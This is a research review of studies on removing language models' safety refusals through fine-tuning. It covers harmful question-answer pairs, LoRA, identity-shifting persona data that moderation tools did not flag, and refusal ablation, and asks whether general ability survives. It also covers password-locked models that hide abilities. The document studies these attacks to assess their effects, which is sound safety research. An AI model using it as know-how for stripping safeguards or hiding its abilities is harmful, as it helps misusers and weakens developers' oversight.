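Some of any change comes from the choice of test questions. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) lists 1,838 questions for PIQA and 6,511 for BIG-Bench Hard. If Yang and colleagues used the full sets, and we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of a before-and-after difference is about 1.5 points on PIQA and 0.75 on BIG-Bench Hard. The falls of 6.3 and 6.4 points are much too large for the choice of questions to explain. But it could explain the 2.5-point fall in Llama-2-13B's mathematics score, which is only about 1.3 standard errors because GSM8K has 1,319 questions.

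Training is also random. A number called the seed determines, among other things, the order in which the model sees its examples, so two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. It scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same test. In the low-scoring run, the model also left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that with this much variation, reliably detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs of each version. Baichuan 2 7B's score on PIQA fell by 6.3 points, and Yang and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

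An error bar from another study can't replace the missing one, because the noise depends heavily on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports accuracy across five fine-tuning seeds on standard language-understanding tasks. Its variances correspond to standard deviations of about 4.3 points on one task and 0.3 on another. PIQA may be among the steadier tests. When Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different seeds, the standard deviation on PIQA was only 0.4 points, although that was pretraining, not fine-tuning.

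The larger swings in the table are therefore probably real differences between the two versions of each model that the researchers tested, but they might not recur if the models were trained again on the same 100 examples. For example, a second training run on Baichuan 2 7B might lower its PIQA score by six points or not at all.

The result on refusals is much more reliable. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on the same data with five random seeds. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. That spread is wide when comparing two defenses, but small next to a jump from 0% to 99.5%. Fraser and colleagues also note that researchers usually run such experiments only once because of the cost.

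### Did the training restore lost ability?

Yang and colleagues suggested that some scores may have risen because safety training had restricted the models' abilities and the new training restored them. If so, removing refusals could make a model more useful on ordinary tasks as well as forbidden ones.

They cite *The Poison of Alignment* (Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues, 2023), which compared models fine-tuned on instruction data with and without answers written to be safe, such as refusals. The models trained with those answers did 4% to 33% worse on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU. This shows that refusals in the training data can make a model worse, but the explanation also requires evidence that later training on harmful answers reverses the loss, which the paper doesn't provide.

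The *Shadow Alignment* results fit the idea poorly. MMLU was one of the benchmarks on which Bekbayev and colleagues found that safety training lowered scores, yet MMLU scores barely changed for any model in the table. The gains also did not increase with the amount of safety training. InternLM-7B gained the most but had the fewest safety examples of any model with a known figure, at 70,000. Baichuan 2 had the most, at 200,000, and its average rose slightly at one size and fell slightly at the other. The number of safety examples is a crude measure, however, and these models differ in many other ways. If safety training restricted models generally, removing it should also improve most tasks together, but Baichuan 2 7B improved at reasoning while getting worse at common sense and at questions in other languages.

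Nikolić and colleagues test this more directly because they had the same model before and after it learned to refuse. Teaching an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to refuse mathematics left its accuracy on humanities and social science questions at about 84%. Teaching it to refuse biology lowered its accuracy on easy competition mathematics from 88.5% to 87.0%. Learning to refuse one subject therefore reduced accuracy on others only slightly, so a later attack has little lost accuracy to restore. A commercial developer's safety training is broader and may reduce accuracy more.

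A change in answer format explains the rises on BIG-Bench Hard at least as well as the removal of refusals does. Grading there requires an exact match, so a model that starts giving its final answer in the expected form scores higher without reasoning any better. It would have helped to settle this if the study had counted the answers the grader could not parse and included a control group of models trained on 100 harmless pairs by the same author. If the control models had made the same gains, removing refusals could not have been the reason.

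### The Llama 2-Chat 70B study

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, extended the result to a much larger model, the most capable open-weight model at its release. They spent less than $200 retraining it with LoRA on machine-generated harmful question-answer pairs. The retrained model refused five of 520 harmful instructions from a public benchmark. It refused five of 783 from the researchers' own benchmark, compared with 744 for the original model. It also stopped refusing most requests for copyrighted material, a category absent from its training data.

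General ability held steady on both benchmarks the researchers tried. MMLU rose from 0.62 to 0.63, and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a short passage, rose from 0.82 to 0.83. Because the scores are given to only two decimal places, each rise could be anything from almost zero to nearly two points. A later revision added Mixtral, a model from another developer, which fell by about 0.7 points on each test. The researchers considered it unaffected, and the choice of questions could produce differences that small.

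Two multiple-choice tests cover only part of general ability, since neither requires the model to work through a calculation, follow a detailed instruction or write more than a single choice. The researchers largely did not measure answer quality. They detected refusals mainly by searching replies for typical refusal phrases, and a person also read the 70B model's replies to the researchers' own benchmark. A compliant but useless reply would have passed. The paper's sample answers are fluent, but without a helpful-only model for comparison, nobody can tell whether they are as good as the model could have produced.

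### What one recipe can show

Both studies show that refusals can be removed with little loss of helpfulness, and they provide several counterexamples to the claim that removal always cripples a model. The researchers were also trying to keep the models useful, as a competent misuser would, so their results are closer to what a determined person can achieve than to what happens in a typical attempt.

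Neither study shows which feature of the data kept the damage low. Every model in *Shadow Alignment* got the same number and kind of pairs from the same source. The scores might have held because there were only 100 examples, because a language model wrote the answers, because the training was light, or because the benchmarks were too insensitive to detect a loss. Yang and colleagues favored the explanation that a language model wrote the answers, arguing that a model can more easily learn from machine-written text without harm, but they didn't train any models on human-written answers for comparison.

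Comparing the two studies doesn't separate the effects of these features, because the studies used different models, answers, training methods and amounts of data. A large harmful effect of one feature may have canceled a protective effect of another, or perhaps none of the features mattered.

Lermen and colleagues also withheld their dataset to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't examine what the model learned from. The few public details come from a follow-up paper, *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024), which describes the dataset as roughly 5,000 pairs of higher quality than an earlier collection of about 18,000. Volkov fine-tuned Llama 3 on both collections but reported only one set of LoRA scores for each model size, so the paper doesn't show whether the better answers preserved more ability.

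### What later work confirmed and qualified

Like the earlier studies, the follow-up concluded that helpfulness was largely preserved. Volkov removed most refusals from Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and reported "minimal performance degradation" on six shortened benchmarks. The average scores support this, falling about 1.5 points for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger. Mathematics again did worse than the average. After LoRA training, the GSM8K score fell from 76.0 to 67.6 in the 8B model and from 91.6 to 87.0 in the 70B model, while several other scores rose. A second fine-tuning method also lowered the GSM8K score at both sizes. The shortened benchmarks estimate a full score from a small selection of questions, so the exact figures are unreliable. But finding a loss in mathematics in a second set of models makes the small falls in *Shadow Alignment* harder to attribute to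 chance.

Nikolić and colleagues provided stronger support for the claim that safety training can be removed with little loss of helpfulness, because they could check whether the answers the model had previously refused to give were correct. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to refuse mathematics or biology questions, then fine-tuned it further so that it answered them again, with accuracy largely intact. However, their data was about as favorable as it could be, because it consisted of legitimate question-answer pairs from the same subject as the test and so trained the ability they measured. Someone fine-tuning on vague or mistaken answers about a dangerous subject would not have that advantage.

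*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, July 2025) provides the most important qualification. It fine-tuned Llama 3 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters on 51 harmful requests with high-quality answers. As in the earlier studies, multiple-choice scores stayed about the same. The test covered knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and the researchers scored it by checking which answer letter the model made most probable as its first token. But when the models wrote answers to 100 harmless trivia questions, another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, typically rated them 10 to 30 percentage points lower after fine-tuning, with smaller losses in larger models.

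Multiple-choice tests alone, like the two in the Llama 2-Chat 70B study, can miss a drop of this kind. It isn't clear how much of the drop is lost accuracy. A judge may also mark down replies that are shorter or plainer than the original model's, and 100 trivia questions are a narrow sample. Still, the drop contrasts sharply with the instruction-following results in *Shadow Alignment*, even though both studies used small sets of harmful pairs and judged whole replies to harmless prompts. The studies differed in their models, answers, training and judges, so we can't tell from these two alone why their results disagree.

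Dombrowski and colleagues made two comparisons that narrow down the cause. Refusal ablation made the models comply without materially lowering the quality of their replies, so removing refusals does not necessarily cause the damage. Fine-tuning on harmless examples also lowered quality, so the damage does not require harmful content. Both kinds of fine-tuning taught the models to imitate answers from an outside source, which makes the distribution mismatch a plausible cause. Testing this would require changing who wrote the answers while keeping the requests and the training the same.

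## Experiments on who wrote the training answers

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang and colleagues gave two reasons for having a language model write their training answers. It was cheaper than paying people, and machine-written text has low entropy, which should let another model learn from it "without hurting model capabilities". They cited an earlier paper that had made the same choice, but they didn't test the claim about capabilities.

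However, fine-tuning makes a model imitate its training answers, so a strong model trained on a weaker one's answers might pick up the weaker model's mistakes. Both ideas could be right because unfamiliar writing should mainly damage general ability, and wrong answers mainly answer quality.

### Entropy and mismatch

Entropy measures how varied an author's choices are. If an author A writes token y with probability A(y) at some point in an answer, the entropy at that point is

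$$H(A) = -\sum_y A(y) \log A(y)$$

An author who always writes the same token there has an entropy of zero. What matters in training, though, is how well the model being trained predicts the text. Its expected loss is

$$\text{expected loss} = H(A) + \text{KL}(A \,\|\, \text{model})$$

where the KL term is the distribution mismatch. Suppose one author always begins a conclusion with "hence", a word to which the model gives a probability of 0.05. The author's entropy is zero, but the model's loss is about 3.0. Another author alternates evenly between "so" and "therefore", exactly as the model does. That author's entropy is 0.69, and so is the model's loss. Training on the consistent author pushes the model hard towards "hence". Training on the varied author has no effect on average, because the pushes towards "so" and "therefore" cancel out.

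Low entropy therefore isn't enough to make training answers harmless. Yang and colleagues' argument also depends on the two models writing alike. That is plausible for chat models trained on much of the same internet text, but it will hold better for some pairs than for others. Researchers who add refusals face the same problem. *ThinkSafe* (2026) points out that a larger model's refusals may differ from those the smaller model would have written, so it has the smaller model write its own.

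### GPT-4 and a weaker author

In an early study, *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (November 2023), Zhan, Fang and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4 on 340 harmful question-answer pairs. The answers came from a version of Llama 2 70B without refusals, a considerably weaker model, so the setup was close to the case behind the imitation worry. After training, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 94.9% of 59 test requests, up from 6.8%. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and ran both models on five benchmarks.

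| Benchmark | GPT-4 before | GPT-4 after | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.820 | 0.813 | 0.690 | 0.687 |
| AGIEval (exams written for people) | 0.533 | 0.514 | 0.392 | 0.397 |
| GSM8K | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 0.851 | 0.821 | 0.549 | 0.552 |
| TruthfulQA, informativeness only | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.998 |

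Zhan and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 stayed useful after training on 340 answers written by Llama 2, a weaker model. This seems right for knowledge. GPT-4 lost less than a point on MMLU and stayed 12 points ahead of GPT-3.5, so the training did not reduce it to Llama 2's level.

After training, GPT-4 did slightly worse on all four tests of ability, with the largest drop, three points, on WinoGrande. GPT-3.5, which was much closer to Llama 2 in ability, improved slightly on three of the four. We would expect this pattern if imitating a weaker author reduced a model's ability, but the evidence here is less certain because the changes are small and the study reports no repeated training runs.

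Two of the benchmarks are poor measures of retained helpfulness. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 solved only 2% of the problems and GPT-4 only 37%, whereas Nikolić and colleagues measured 82.1% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The most likely explanation is that the test did not let the OpenAI models work through problems in steps, in which case it could not have detected damage to their reasoning. The other measure, informativeness on TruthfulQA, records whether a reply offers any information, true or not. A model that has learned to stop declining questions will score higher, so the rise is not evidence of greater ability.

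The study offers little evidence about the quality of the fine-tuned model's answers. An expert judged whether each reply to a harmful request gave useful information, but nobody compared the replies with the best GPT-4 could have produced. In one case study, with extra prompting, the fine-tuned model gave detailed answers on a subject that open models of the time handled badly. This suggests it was using its own knowledge, not just what it had learned from Llama 2. But this is one anecdote, and the researchers don't report checking the details.

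Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one model to write the training answers. Their results show that training on a weaker model's answers need not ruin a stronger model, but they don't show whether answers from a better model would have avoided the small losses.

### Training compared with refusal ablation

Dombrowski and colleagues report trivia ratings for six Llama 3 models and five of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. They fine-tuned each model separately on 51 harmful pairs, on 50 pairs with harmless answers and on 1,000 pairs with harmless answers. They also applied refusal ablation to most of the models. The ratings fell after fine-tuning but not after refusal ablation. The table gives each version's average rating on a scale from 0 to 100.

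| Model | Original | Refusal ablation | 51 harmful pairs | 50 harmless pairs | 1,000 harmless pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 80 | 81 | 58 | 65 | 73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89 | 87 | 74 | 73 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93 | 92 | 70 | 83 | 81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97 | 98 | 84 | 87 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97 | – | 92 | 91 | 89 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 87 | 82 | 69 | 68 | 71 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93 | 93 | 88 | 87 | 77 |
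| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95 | 94 | 88 | 83 | 84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 97 | 97 | 89 | 86 | 84 |

(The remaining two models, an older 70B Llama and the smallest Qwen, show similar losses after fine-tuning.)

Across these nine models, the average rating fell by 12.9 points after training on the harmful pairs, 11.7 after the 50 harmless pairs and 11.4 after the 1,000 harmless pairs. In the eight models that went through ablation, the average fell by 0.9 points.

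With only 100 questions, some of the differences could be due to chance. The 405B model's five-point drop is about one and a half standard errors, but the 8B model's 23-point drop is far too large to be due to chance.

The 8B Llama complied with 73% of dangerous biology requests after training on the harmful pairs and with 98% after ablation. The ablated version also wrote better answers to harmless questions.

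The 51 harmful pairs did slightly less damage than the 50 harmless ones in six of the nine models and more in the other three, so the harmful content probably didn't cause the damage. The results can't show whether distribution mismatch did, because Dombrowski and colleagues never trained a model on the same requests with answers by different authors. They also don't say who wrote the harmful answers.

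The comparison with ablation is also uneven, because the ablation method is designed to reject any edit that noticeably changes the model's output on harmless prompts, and the fine-tuning had no equivalent constraint. The amount and intensity of training also varied between models and between datasets.

### Short answers

A model can learn brevity from whoever wrote its training answers. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) studied what happens when models learn new facts from short answers. They fine-tuned three models of about 4 billion parameters on 9,600 question-answer pairs about either energy and engineering or recent biomedical research. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, compared with about 340 for the models' own answers to general instructions.

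Scores on four tests that require a written answer, covering instruction-following, mathematics, reasoning and coding, fell by an average of 35 points. Scores on MMLU, where Shi and colleagues took the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, fell by 0.4 points. The typical reply to an instruction shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked for a letter to a friend, one fine-tuned model wrote a single eight-word sentence, while the original model had written 155 words. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the grading program couldn't extract an answer from 45% of replies, up from 6%.

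Much of the apparent loss of ability may therefore be a change in how the models answer. This matters when assessing a release, because a misuser could perhaps reverse a habit of brevity more easily than restore lost knowledge. Such a change would also plausibly explain the trivia results. The sample harmful answers that Dombrowski and colleagues print are only a few sentences long, contain little information and mostly ask the user for more details. A model that learned to answer trivia questions in that way would get lower ratings even if it had lost no knowledge.

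The more reassuring studies used longer training answers. In *Shadow Alignment*, the answers averaged between 145 and 196 words, depending on the category of request, and Zhan and colleagues' request-and-answer pairs averaged about 258 tokens. Answer length might therefore explain some of the disagreement between studies. But the studies also differ in their models, training and tests, and nobody has varied length alone while removing refusals.

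Brevity does not explain everything that Shi and colleagues found. The fine-tuned models scored only 11 points lower on length requirements, but at least 55 points lower on several kinds of structure or content requirements. Across 60 fine-tuned models, those whose replies shrank more tended to lose more accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.84 on three of the tests. But on questions the original model had answered correctly, failures were also more common when the new reply was much longer than the original.

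### Changing only the author

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have removed a model's refusals several times using the same requests and training while changing only who wrote the answers. The closest evidence comes from studies of ordinary fine-tuning.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, directly tested whether predictable answers do less damage. Perplexity is the usual measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

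$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\right)$$

Here N is the number of tokens in the answer. The expression in brackets is the average loss per token, so perplexity is 1 if the model gives every correct token a probability of 1, and 2 if it gives each a probability of 0.5. For Llama 3 8B, human-written solutions to a set of coding exercises had an average perplexity of 4.83. When the model rephrased those solutions, the figure fell to 1.69. The model's own solutions, filtered for correctness, had a perplexity of 1.16. The probability of a typical token was therefore about 0.21 in the human solutions and 0.86 in the model's own.

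Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on each version, using either the coding exercises or competition mathematics. They then tested each model on four tasks outside its training data: the subject it had not been trained on, grade-school mathematics, science questions and database queries. The table gives the average relative change in scores on these tasks.

| Training answers | Coding, Llama 3 8B | Coding, Gemma 2 2B | Mathematics, Llama 3 8B | Mathematics, Gemma 2 2B |
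|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's own answers | −34.7% | −38.2% | −14.1% | −36.7% |
| Dataset's answers, rephrased by the model | −5.3% | −3.2% | −1.1% | −14.1% |
| The model's own answers | +3.1% | −8.1% | +0.3% | −1.7% |
| Dataset's answers, ignoring the most surprising tokens | −0.2% | +0.4% | −0.3% | −2.9% |

Training on the human-written coding solutions lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 72.6% to 18.5%, while training on its own solutions raised it to 78.4%. Wu and colleagues also trained it on coding solutions written by several other models, from GPT-4o down to the smallest Gemma. Solutions with higher perplexity generally led to more forgetting, and the human-written ones were among the most damaging.

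This supports Yang and colleagues' practical claim that training on machine-written answers can damage a model less than training on human-written ones. The last row of the table also supports their explanation, because the human solutions did almost no damage when training skipped their most surprising tokens, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the total.

However, further tests on Gemma 2 2B suggest that surprise is only part of the explanation. Skipping a random quarter of the tokens reduced its performance loss from 38.2% to 8.6%, and skipping the *least* surprising quarter reduced it to 7.9%. More than three quarters of the improvement therefore came from skipping tokens, regardless of which ones. The intensity of training also mattered. When trained on the human solutions with a much lower learning rate, Llama 3 8B lost only 1.6% on other tasks and Gemma lost 4.7%, and the lower rate did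 not make either model worse at coding. Piskorz and colleagues likewise found that who wrote the answers made little difference when training was gentle.

Mistral 7B was an exception when trained on coding. Its scores on other tasks rose by an average of about 5% after training on the human solutions and fell by about 1% after training on its own. With mathematics, it followed the usual pattern, losing about 26% after training on the dataset's answers and almost nothing after training on its own. Some of that 26% comes from a GSM8K score of zero, which more likely reflects a change in how the model presented its answers than a complete loss of arithmetic.

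Shi and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, although they varied who wrote the protective data, not who wrote the new material. Their models replayed 9,600 general instructions while learning the new facts. The answers to those instructions came from the model itself in one version and from the dataset in the other. Both versions used the same prompts, loss and number of training steps.

Without replay, the models lost an average of 28.1 points across five benchmarks. This measure counts any improvement as zero, so gains on one benchmark don't offset losses on another. Replaying the dataset's answers reduced the loss to 7.5 points, and replaying the model's own answers reduced it to 3.1. Both versions learned the new facts about equally well.

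| Benchmark | Change with the dataset's answers, points | Change with the model's own answers, points |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | −7.4 | −4.0 |
| Competition mathematics | −4.3 | −0.3 |
| Difficult reasoning | −6.7 | +0.8 |
| MMLU | −5.3 | −0.9 |
| Coding | −10.9 | −5.7 |

The effect has the same direction on every benchmark, but its size depends on the model. On MMLU, one of the three models lost 18.2 points in one subject area and 12.3 in the other when it replayed the dataset's answers. The other models' scores hardly changed, so these two results account for nearly all of the average MMLU loss. The mathematics result shows that who wrote the answers affects more than reply length, because accuracy fell by 4.3 points even though replies stayed about as long as the original model's. Shi and colleagues did not test whether any of the models kept their refusals.

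Two other studies of learning new facts or concepts point the same way. In *Keep the General, Inject the Specific* (2025), replacing an outside model's training responses with the model's own improved the retention of general abilities by 10.8%. *Cortex* (2026) found a much larger effect in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Replacing the model's own answers to a fixed set of rehearsal questions with answers by Gemini 3 Pro lowered its MMLU accuracy from 75.8% to 15.9%. Gemini 3 Pro is the stronger model, so a weak author can't explain the drop. The final accuracy is also well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer and may have kept more knowledge than the score reflects.

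Like the experiment by Piskorz and colleagues, the *Cortex* experiment changed who wrote the text but not the source of the token probabilities that the model learned to match. Authorship hardly mattered in the experiment by Piskorz and colleagues, but the models that wrote the text there belonged to the same family, while those in *Cortex* came from different developers. Authorship may therefore matter much more when the outside model writes very differently, though the experiments also differed in their tasks and training.

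Self-written answers are not always better, as Chen, Razin and colleagues found when they trained a small model on its own MMLU answers. Together, the experiments make it likely that training on unfamiliar writing increases forgetting, particularly when training is intense. They don't show how large the effect would be in safety removal, which often uses far fewer examples and trains the model on answers it would usually have refused to write.

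### Wrong answers

Wu and colleagues kept only correct answers, so their experiments show the effect of unfamiliar writing, not bad answers. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) tested bad answers more directly. The researchers trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password by fine-tuning on demonstrations.

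On tasks that required a long text, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the model's hidden performance, and good demonstrations from one set of problems also restored performance on others. The model recovered less when the demonstrations were often wrong or when it couldn't imitate them well, and adding more demonstrations did not make up the difference.

If refusals behave like password locks, training on a weak writer's answers could limit a model to worse answers than it is capable of giving. That would be a real disadvantage for a misuser who had only a weak model to write the training answers. It is less clear how this fits with the GPT-4 study, where a strong model trained on a weaker one's answers did not obviously become less useful. That study had no correct answers to check the replies to harmful requests against, so such a loss could have gone unnoticed.

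Nikolić and colleagues trained their models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, which meant they could check the replies. Before refusal training, Llama 3.1 70B scored 93.9% on GSM8K and 79.2% on biology. The version trained to refuse mathematics refused 95.5% of GSM8K problems.

Some prompts that got past the refusals carried a jailbreak tax (the share of the original accuracy lost) of around 90% on GSM8K, while further fine-tuning on legitimate question-answer pairs carried little. (The high tax on prompts may be fading. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found an average loss of 33.1% for Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 when it reasoned at length.)

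The fine-tuning result is a favorable case because the training answers were legitimate and covered the subject of the test. The measure also excludes questions the model fails to answer in the required format, so a model that had learned the habits Shi and colleagues describe could give far fewer usable answers and still show a low tax.

The same design could measure how much poor training answers reduce accuracy. Researchers could fine-tune copies of the refusing model on the same questions, using answers of known accuracy from a weaker model, a stronger model and the model itself, then compare the copies' accuracy. If the copies learned the weaker model's mistakes, their loss of accuracy would grow with its error rate. If fine-tuning mainly taught them to stop refusing, the loss would stay small whoever wrote the answers.

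## Experiments with training data that contain no harmful answers

Training can weaken refusals even when no example contains a harmful request or a harmful answer. Experiments with harmless data can therefore test the prediction that damage to a model's other abilities depends on how much training changes the model, regardless of what the data contains.

### How harmless examples weaken refusals

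In ordinary instruction data, nearly every answer starts on the task at once. Training on such data makes the model more likely to begin this way, and Lu and colleagues argue that the effect spreads to other prompts that the model represents similarly. Many harmful requests look like harmless ones in form, since both may ask for a letter, a list or some code.

A small shift toward compliance is enough to change some answers. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of complying with one harmful request and a 1% chance of complying with another. If training triples the odds of complying, those chances become 56% and 3%. A model that always chooses its most likely opening would then answer the first request but still refuse the second. We might therefore expect ordinary data to remove some refusals and leave most in place.

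Identity-shifting data works more directly, by training the model to describe itself as an obedient assistant and to begin its answers by agreeing. Once the model has begun a reply this way, it is unlikely to refuse.

In October 2023, Qi and colleagues tried both kinds of data alongside harmful question-answer pairs. They tested each model on 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies with the top score before and after training.

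| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful pairs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The identity-shifting figures are the highest that each model reached over several lengths of training.)

Training on the ten persona examples reduced refusals almost as much as training on 100 harmful pairs, and none of the moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried flagged the examples. The researchers also addressed the model as the persona during the safety test. The original models refused when addressed the same way, so the training made the difference, but the result doesn't show how the trained model responds to a user who never mentions the persona.

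### Which abilities the researchers tested

Qi and colleagues reported general ability only for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and not for every dataset.

| Training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo | MT-Bench, 1 to 10 | Legal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 8.00 | Tested |
| 100 harmful pairs | 7.46 | Tested |
| 10 identity-shifting examples | 6.62 | Not tested |
| Alpaca | 6.68 | Not tested |
| Dolly | Not tested | Not tested |

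They did not test how much helpfulness Llama 2 retained with any of the datasets. Its 72.1% therefore shows that the model complied, but not how useful it remained for ordinary work.

The harmless datasets reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's helpfulness more than the harmful one did. The persona model lost 1.38 points and the Alpaca model 1.32, compared with 0.54 for the model trained on harmful pairs. Both harmless datasets brought GPT-3.5 down to about the level of Llama-2-13B-Chat, which scores 6.65. The loss also wasn't proportional to the number of refusals removed, since Alpaca lowered the score about as much as the persona data but left most refusals in place.

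MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and the scores have no reported error bars. If the change in score had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across questions, the standard error of the average change would be about 0.28 points. The losses from the harmless datasets would then be too large for the choice of questions to explain, while the loss from the harmful pairs would be just under two standard errors.

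### Why the comparison with harmful pairs is weak

The three trained models differed in much more than the harmfulness of their training data, so these scores do not show that harmless data generally reduces ability more than harmful pairs do.

GPT-3.5 was trained for twice as many epochs on the ten persona examples as on the 100 harmful pairs, and for one epoch on Alpaca, a far larger dataset. Counting repeats, the persona model processed only a fifth as many examples as the harmful-pair model, yet its MT-Bench score fell more than twice as much. The number of examples processed can't explain that difference, but repetition might.

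The two sets of answers also differed in style. The harmful pairs came from a public collection of adversarial conversations, while the researchers wrote the persona examples by hand. They didn't match the two sets for answer length, which matters because models trained on short answers learn to answer briefly.

Each dataset had its own system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), and only the persona test reworded the harmful requests. Because of these differences, the share of the same requests to which the original GPT-3.5 gave replies with the top harmfulness score ranged from 0% to 5.5%. Qi and colleagues give the system prompt for the legal tasks but not the one for MT-Bench. If the MT-Bench questions invoked the persona, the grader may have lowered scores because of the persona's mannerisms.

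Finally, each MT-Bench score comes from a single trained version of one closed model, and OpenAI's service controlled nearly all the details of training.

Dombrowski and colleagues compared more evenly matched amounts of data, about 50 examples of each kind, and found that the harmful and harmless pairs did similar damage. This result doesn't support the larger gap in the GPT-3.5 scores.

Other results from 2025 show smaller losses. In *Attack via Overfitting* (2025), ten models, each trained on ten harmless examples, mostly kept their benchmark performance, though GSM8K scores fell in eight of them, by up to 4.9 points, and MMLU scores fell by up to 4.1 points among the five open-weight models. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that small selections of harmless examples could weaken refusals about as much as purely harmful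 data, with minimal effect on MT-Bench scores. The loss therefore varies with the harmless data used, and training on a whole instruction dataset can reduce helpfulness more than training on a few examples while removing fewer refusals.

### How a persona could lower answer quality

Like a habit of brevity, a stock opening can spoil written answers without affecting a multiple-choice score. Suppose a multiple-choice test compares the probabilities a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and the original model gives them 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. After persona training, the model puts 0.90 of its probability on its stock opening. The letters' probabilities fall to 0.06, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005, but A is still the most likely of the four, so the score doesn't change.

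In written answers, the same habit makes every reply worse. The stock opening adds nothing, and it breaks any instruction to reply in one word or in a set format. A persona trained never to object may also accept a false premise or skip a question it needed to ask. MT-Bench grades whole replies, so its scores can reflect all of these faults. They could also affect answers to requests the model used to refuse, where someone misusing the model would want it to point out a mistaken assumption.

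This is a plausible explanation for the persona model's low score, but Qi and colleagues did not give that model a multiple-choice test. A simple check would be to delete the stock opening from each reply and grade the rest. If that recovered most of the lost 1.38 points, the damage would be mainly to how the model presents its answers.

Multiple-choice scores don't always hold up better than scores on written answers. On the seven legal tasks, the model trained on harmful pairs improved on all three that required written text and got worse on all four that required a yes, a no or a choice from a list. Its accuracy on one yes-or-no task fell from 70.9% to 59.8%. The average over the seven tasks fell by only about one point because the gains offset most of the losses.

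The evidence on answer quality is limited. Qi and colleagues argue that their models wrote high-quality harmful answers, since GPT-4 gave its top score only to replies that fully carried out the request. The scoring rules exclude many empty replies but don't cover factual accuracy.

A second measure in the paper suggests that the Alpaca model more often gave replies that neither refused outright nor fully complied. About 45% of its replies contained none of the usual refusal phrases, but only 32% got the top score. For the persona model and the harmful-pair model, the two figures were within four points of each other. Some of the Alpaca model's partial replies may have been poor attempts, and others may have been polite evasions, like one reply in the study that answered a request to promote reckless betting with advice on responsible gambling.

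### Lost knowledge or changed behavior

A model that stops refusing may have lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still tell them apart and answer anyway. Qi and colleagues suggested that forgetting, or a conflict between being helpful and being harmless, might cause refusal loss after training on harmless data, but they didn't test either explanation.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (November 2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using five harmless datasets. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of these versions.

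To look inside the models, they used linear probes. A probe takes the model's internal activations h at one point in the text and computes a score,

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

where the weights w and the constant b are chosen so that harmful requests score high and harmless ones score low. Cao and colleagues fitted the probes on each original model, then applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. If training had erased or scrambled the distinction, the old probe would have stopped working.

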